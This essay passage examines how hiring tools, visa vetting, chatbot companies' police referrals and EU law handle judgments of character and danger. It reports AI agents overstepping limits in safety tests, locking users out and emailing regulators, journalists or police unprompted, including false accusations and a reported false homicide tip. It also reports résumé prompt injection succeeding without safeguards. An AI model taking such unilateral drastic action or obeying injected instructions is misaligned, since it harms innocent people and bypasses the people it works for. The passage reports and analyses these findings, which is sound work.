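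In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 discrimination case, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged them because of age, race or disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, and in June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. In one surviving claim, the applicants allege that the tools penalised employment gaps that tend to result from medical leave. A screener that treated such a gap as a lack of commitment would be attributing the effect of a situation to a trait. No court has yet ruled in either case on whether any score was accurate.

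### Social media checks and "good moral character"

The US government also judges people from short records when it decides whom to admit. Since 2019, most visa applicants have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In June 2025 the State Department announced that it would review the online presence of all student and exchange applicants, and told them to make their profiles public. It extended the review to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants that December, and to other visa categories from 30 March 2026.

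US visa officials look for attitudes as well as security threats. News organisations reported in June 2025 that the State Department had told consular officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government or founding principles. A sarcastic post about a president might express contempt for the country, support for the other party, or a passing mood, and the officer may have to interpret it in translation.

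The US State Department's 2025 announcements about visa vetting did not attribute the judgment to AI, so they do not show that a language model makes these decisions. The clearest report of AI in related work came from the news site Axios in March 2025. It said the department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of people who already held student visas, looking for apparent support for Hamas as a reason to revoke them. Neither the announcements nor the Axios report gave an error rate.

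Software can affect a decision without making it. If a program searches a person's 3,000 posts and shows an officer only the three most hostile, the officer could interpret all three correctly and still misjudge the person. The judge in the earlier example had the same problem, having seen one theft and none of the ten occasions on which the employee didn't steal.

Applicants for naturalisation in the US must show "good moral character", usually over the previous five years, and certain crimes, such as murder, rule it out permanently. In August 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services told its officers to weigh positive evidence, such as caring for relatives, steady work and paying taxes, and not just check for misconduct. The agency's memorandum assigns this task to officers, not to AI. They face the difficulty that Sun and Schwitzgebel identified, since people don't agree on how many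 years of caring for a parent make up for a habit of reckless driving.

Unlike a psychologist's test of character, the legal test depends partly on consensus, because a federal regulation requires officers to take account of the standards of the average citizen in the applicant's community. Models are fairly good at predicting what most people think. But a prediction of how neighbours would judge an act is useful only if the applicant did it, and a model can't establish that from a file.

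### One system and many employers

One reason to use models is that human interviewers form impressions within 30 seconds, overlook circumstances and tire during a long day. A chatbot can conduct thousands of interviews a day, so an employer could question every applicant rather than only those whose résumés passed a quick review. Consistent rules can also work better than individual discretion. Roy and colleagues cite research linking managers' decisions to overrule a hiring test with shorter employee tenure.

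That argument supports applying a valid test consistently, and it is strongest for qualifications. If a rating of integrity isn't valid, applying it to everyone only makes the errors uniform. Having a person approve each decision may not correct these errors. Roy and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

Uniform errors do more harm when many employers use the same system. Suppose a suitable applicant applies for ten jobs, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 20% of suitable people. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one system that reads the application the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Suitable applicants average two wrongful rejections in either case, but with the shared system every employer rejects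 the same fifth of them.

Using the same algorithm can also hurt employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when competing firms do this, the overall quality of their hires can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. One reason is that a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere has no independent assessment of the remaining applicants.

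Workday alone has more than 11,500 clients, according to Epstein Becker Green, though their jobs and screening methods differ. Buying from different vendors may also reduce shared errors less than expected. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, 12% to 13% of errors were shared by more than half of the nine models. If each model had erred independently on 17% of pairs, roughly their average, the figure would have been about 3%. Some of the excess probably comes from pairs that were hard for any reader, or from flaws in the test résumés. Human recruiters also share habits, such as distrusting career gaps, so their errors wouldn't be fully independent either.

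Applicants will also adapt to whatever a system rewards. Suppose 40% of honest applicants and 20% of dishonest ones describe a time when they reported their own mistake. Such a story doubles the odds that an applicant is honest. Once career advisers, or the applicants' own chatbots, recommend including one, 90% of both groups may do so, and the story will no longer help distinguish them. Dishonest applicants also have an advantage because they are willing to invent one.

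Some applicants hide instructions to the model in their résumés. When Roy and colleagues tested this, the instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% of the time once the system clearly separated résumé text from the employer's instructions. This separation protects the model from instructions in a résumé, but not from a false account that it treats as evidence.

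A wrongly rejected applicant may find it very hard to contest a judgment of character. A nurse wrongly reported as unlicensed can produce the licence, but a nurse labelled an "introvert", or given 2 out of 5 for integrity, has no equivalent document, and the vendor may have no record of any specific act behind the label. The right to dispute errors, which Kistler and Bhaumik want the court to enforce, would let applicants correct the facts used in a score. To challenge the inference drawn from those facts, they would also need to know which ones the system relied on. A model's explanation is unreliable evidence of that, since Roy and colleagues found that the reasons the models gave often did not match their decisions.

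## Judging who is dangerous or has done wrong

An applicant can lose a job because of a mistaken integrity score. When an AI company misjudges whether a user is dangerous, it can send police to a harmless person's home or fail to prevent an attack. The company often has only a few conversations to judge from, and the user may have been joking, writing fiction or describing a real plan.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

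On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed them. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

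After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed that account, and a lower threshold for calling the police would not have fixed this failure.

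Some of the evidence lay outside ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026, republished from Al Jazeera) reports that in October 2026 US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack. A chatbot company has only its own part of the record, while police can combine records from several companies with what relatives and teachers know. This is a good argument for referring uncertain cases to the police.

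Seven families of people killed or injured in the attack have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The full conversations would help show whether staff overlooked a plan or faced an ambiguous story. For example, Al Jazeera cites reports that ChatGPT described how a shotgun would perform in a crowded classroom. If reviewers had that exchange in June 2025, their decision is much harder to defend than if the exchange took place later, on the second account.

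### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software and people divide the work:

1. Automated systems search users' conversations and behaviour for signs of harmful activity. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
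3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Software chooses which conversations the reviewers read, so they can correct its false alarms but have little chance of catching what it misses. The software's threshold for flagging a conversation may therefore matter as much as the rule for calling the police. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would reassess these thresholds periodically.

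OpenAI still requires a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before it calls the police, as it did in 2025. But under the newer criteria, reviewers can find such a risk on less evidence, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

This change makes the decision depend more on judging the person. A user who names a school, a gun and a date has given evidence of a plan, and police can check whether the gun exists. Without those details, reviewers have to infer that someone who writes about violence is likely to commit it. The user's state of mind may be obvious from the conversation, but predicting violence from it is closer to the judgments of character that strangers and models often get wrong.

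O'Leary's statement about the June 2025 account was also made in hindsight, and anyone who knows that a user became a killer will read the conversations differently. OpenAI could test the new criteria by mixing the files of less well-known attackers with hundreds of similar files and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. That would also show how many harmless users reviewers would refer under the criteria.

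### Missed attacks and false reports

Supporters of a lower threshold can point to eight deaths that an earlier police visit might have prevented. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

A lower threshold would also catch more people who meant no harm. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. His examples were a novelist working out a murder plot and a student researching dangerous pathogens. OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*,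 published by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

Users whom nobody reports also lose privacy. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. Better judgments may therefore require companies to examine more of what harmless people write, including people who discuss violent thoughts with a chatbot because they want help. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was probably "a bridge too far" for her, though she also took seriously the danger that AI could help people plan mass killings.

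A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a report was justified. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither detained nor charged him. His explanation may be true, but someone who had meant the threat would have good reason to give the same one. However, Anthropic had reported a specific statement about a specific person, which police could investigate without judging the user's character.

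*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the other case, which involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The prosecution's evidence came from two months of ChatGPT conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

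If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators saw only a selection of the conversation. A message such as "then he waits by the door" could continue a story the chatbot had suggested, or it could answer a question about a real plan. An assessor needs both sides of the conversation to tell which.

### Why one missed case can't show where the threshold should be

Suppose two companies each review 10,000 flagged accounts, and 20 of the users at each company are planning an attack. Both start with a strict rule for calling the police and consider a looser one.

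| | Referred under the strict rule | Of these, planning an attack | Extra people referred under the looser rule | Of these, planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 10 | 950 | 9 |
| Company B | 50 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Under the strict rule, both companies miss ten people who are planning attacks. If one of those people kills someone, reporters will find the same thing at either company, that staff reviewed the account and decided not to refer it. But the looser rule would send police to 941 more harmless people at Company A and only one more at Company B.

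A missed attack shows that the strict rule can fail. The case for changing the rule depends on the extra people that the looser one would catch, and on what happens to them. Let p be the probability that a user will carry out an attack if nobody intervenes, and q the probability that a referral would prevent it. If the attack would do harm L and each referral does harm C, a referral does more good than harm on average when

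p > C / (qL).

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a police visit, and a referral would prevent half of attacks, a visit is worthwhile when p is above 0.02%. If referrals usually lead to weeks in detention, an attack might be only 200 times as bad as a referral, and p would have to be above 1%. People can reasonably disagree about these weights. The formula also leaves out the privacy that everyone loses when a company monitors conversations.

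The same reasoning can justify milder measures on weaker evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause accounts where this happened repeatedly (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). These measures do less harm than a police visit if the software is wrong, but they may also prevent less. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's first account, for example, but she had a second one.

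To estimate p, a company would have to find out what happened to the people it referred and to those it reviewed but didn't refer. Outcomes in the referred group are hard to interpret, because someone who never attacks anyone may have been harmless or may have stopped because police intervened. What the police found, such as a weapon or a written plan, would be better evidence than whether an attack took place.

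The group of unreferred users would have to be large because attacks are so rare. If a company followed 300 of them and none became violent, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.02%, the company would have to follow about 15,000 users and find no attacks. Matching that many people to police records would seriously intrude on their privacy, so an independent body with legal safeguards might be better placed to do it than the company.

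### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Referrals are rare, but the number doesn't show how many were justified. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for arrests, charges, countries or earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt.

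OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives an exact count of child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 (126,597), but no comparable figure for referrals about violence. It also reports 28 emergency requests for user data in the same period, but these are requests from governments, not referrals by OpenAI.

Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI says it reviews the appeals. The number of successful appeals would help show how often bans are mistaken. It would be a poor measure of mistaken police reports, because a person may never learn that a company reported them, and someone who deserved a ban for breaking the rules may still have been no danger to anyone. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. Outsiders would learn most from a table showing what happened to cases from the automated flag to the final outcome, including those that reviewers dismissed.

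### AI agents that report wrongdoing

In OpenAI's process, people decide whether to call the police. A language model that works as an agent, with access to files and email, can report someone without asking anybody. Anthropic described such behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document about the models' capabilities and safety tests. When testers gave Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing, control of a computer and an instruction to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic action, sometimes locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found evidence of fraud in a drug trial and wrote to US regulators.

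The accusation in that example was correct because the testers had written the fraud into the files. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. For example, an agent in real use may see two payments to one supplier without seeing the bank's notice that the first had failed.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested agents on a wider set of staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied greatly between model families. Agents reported misconduct more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. None of these changes affected whether the misconduct had taken place, so the rates depended on the agent's situation as well as the evidence. An employer could therefore change how often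 an agent accused people by rewriting a general instruction about ethics.

Because the misconduct in these scenarios was real within the story, a high reporting rate can't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent person. An agent that reported 90% of guilty people and 1% of innocent ones would have the same reporting rate in these scenarios as one that reported 90% of both.

In 2025, Anthropic found some evidence of false accusations when it tested Petri, a tool that uses one model to probe the behaviour of others. Models sometimes tried to report companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding to the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than to actual harm. The examples are too artificial to give a realistic error rate, but they show that a model can make an accusation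 even when it has been given evidence that the accusation is false. Al Jazeera reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to real police in Philadelphia.

A more informative test would give agents three versions of the same file. Suppose Dana, the invented employee, has approved two identical payments to a supplier. In the first version, another document shows that the second payment went to Dana's own bank account. In the second, a document shows that the first payment had failed. The third has neither document. A careful agent would report Dana in the first case, do nothing in the second and ask someone in the third. Researchers could then count missed fraud, false accusations and unnecessary questions separately.

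The wording of an agent's report also matters. An accountant can check "These two payments have the same invoice number" in minutes. "Dana is stealing from the company" adds a conclusion about intent, and "Dana is dishonest" adds another about character. An agent that relies on a colleague's complaint also needs to consider the colleague's motives, which models tend to interpret charitably.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that it is still legally unsettled who is liable when a machine wrongly reports someone. The paper also asks whether the EU's protections for whistleblowers cover people who delegate the reporting to an AI agent.

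### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act restricts some of these judgments. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned a short list of practices, two of which concern judgments of character. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time from their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality. Such a score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. An agency that denied someone housing benefit because of rude posts on a gaming forum could break the rule in both ways. A chatbot company that banned a user for threats made on its own service would be much less likely to break it,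 because the behaviour and the penalty belong to the same setting. A rating based on a single post may fall outside the ban, because the ban refers to evaluation over a period of time.

The other ban forbids using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or economic situation. The Act's introductory text lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own.

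An exception allows AI systems to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, detectives who have records of a suspect's bank transfers to an arms dealer may use AI to help analyse them. The exception does not apply if they start without such facts and a model classifies someone as having a violent personality, even if an officer approves the classification.

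Because of the word "solely", a system that combines a personality assessment with evidence of past offences may be legal, though the Act treats many such police systems as high-risk and imposes further requirements on them. The Act doesn't specify how much the other evidence has to contribute, so a vendor could add one weakly relevant fact to a personality score and argue that the prediction is no longer based on personality alone.

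In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans. Under these, the rule on predicting crime can apply to private companies that act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of certain crimes, such as banks checking for money laundering. It generally doesn't apply when a company screens customers to protect its own business and any assessment of criminal risk is incidental. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay and simplify other requirements. It did not propose changing either ban.

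Article 5 could allow or prohibit a chatbot company's referrals, depending on what they are based on. In many countries a threat to kill a named person is itself a crime, so a message containing one can be a verifiable fact about an offence. A prediction that a user will become violent because their conversations resemble those of past attackers is much closer to what Article 5 prohibits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks, to alert the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. That duty covers crimes that are likely to take place as well as those that already have, so a company may have to report a suspected plan before it can be sure the user means it.
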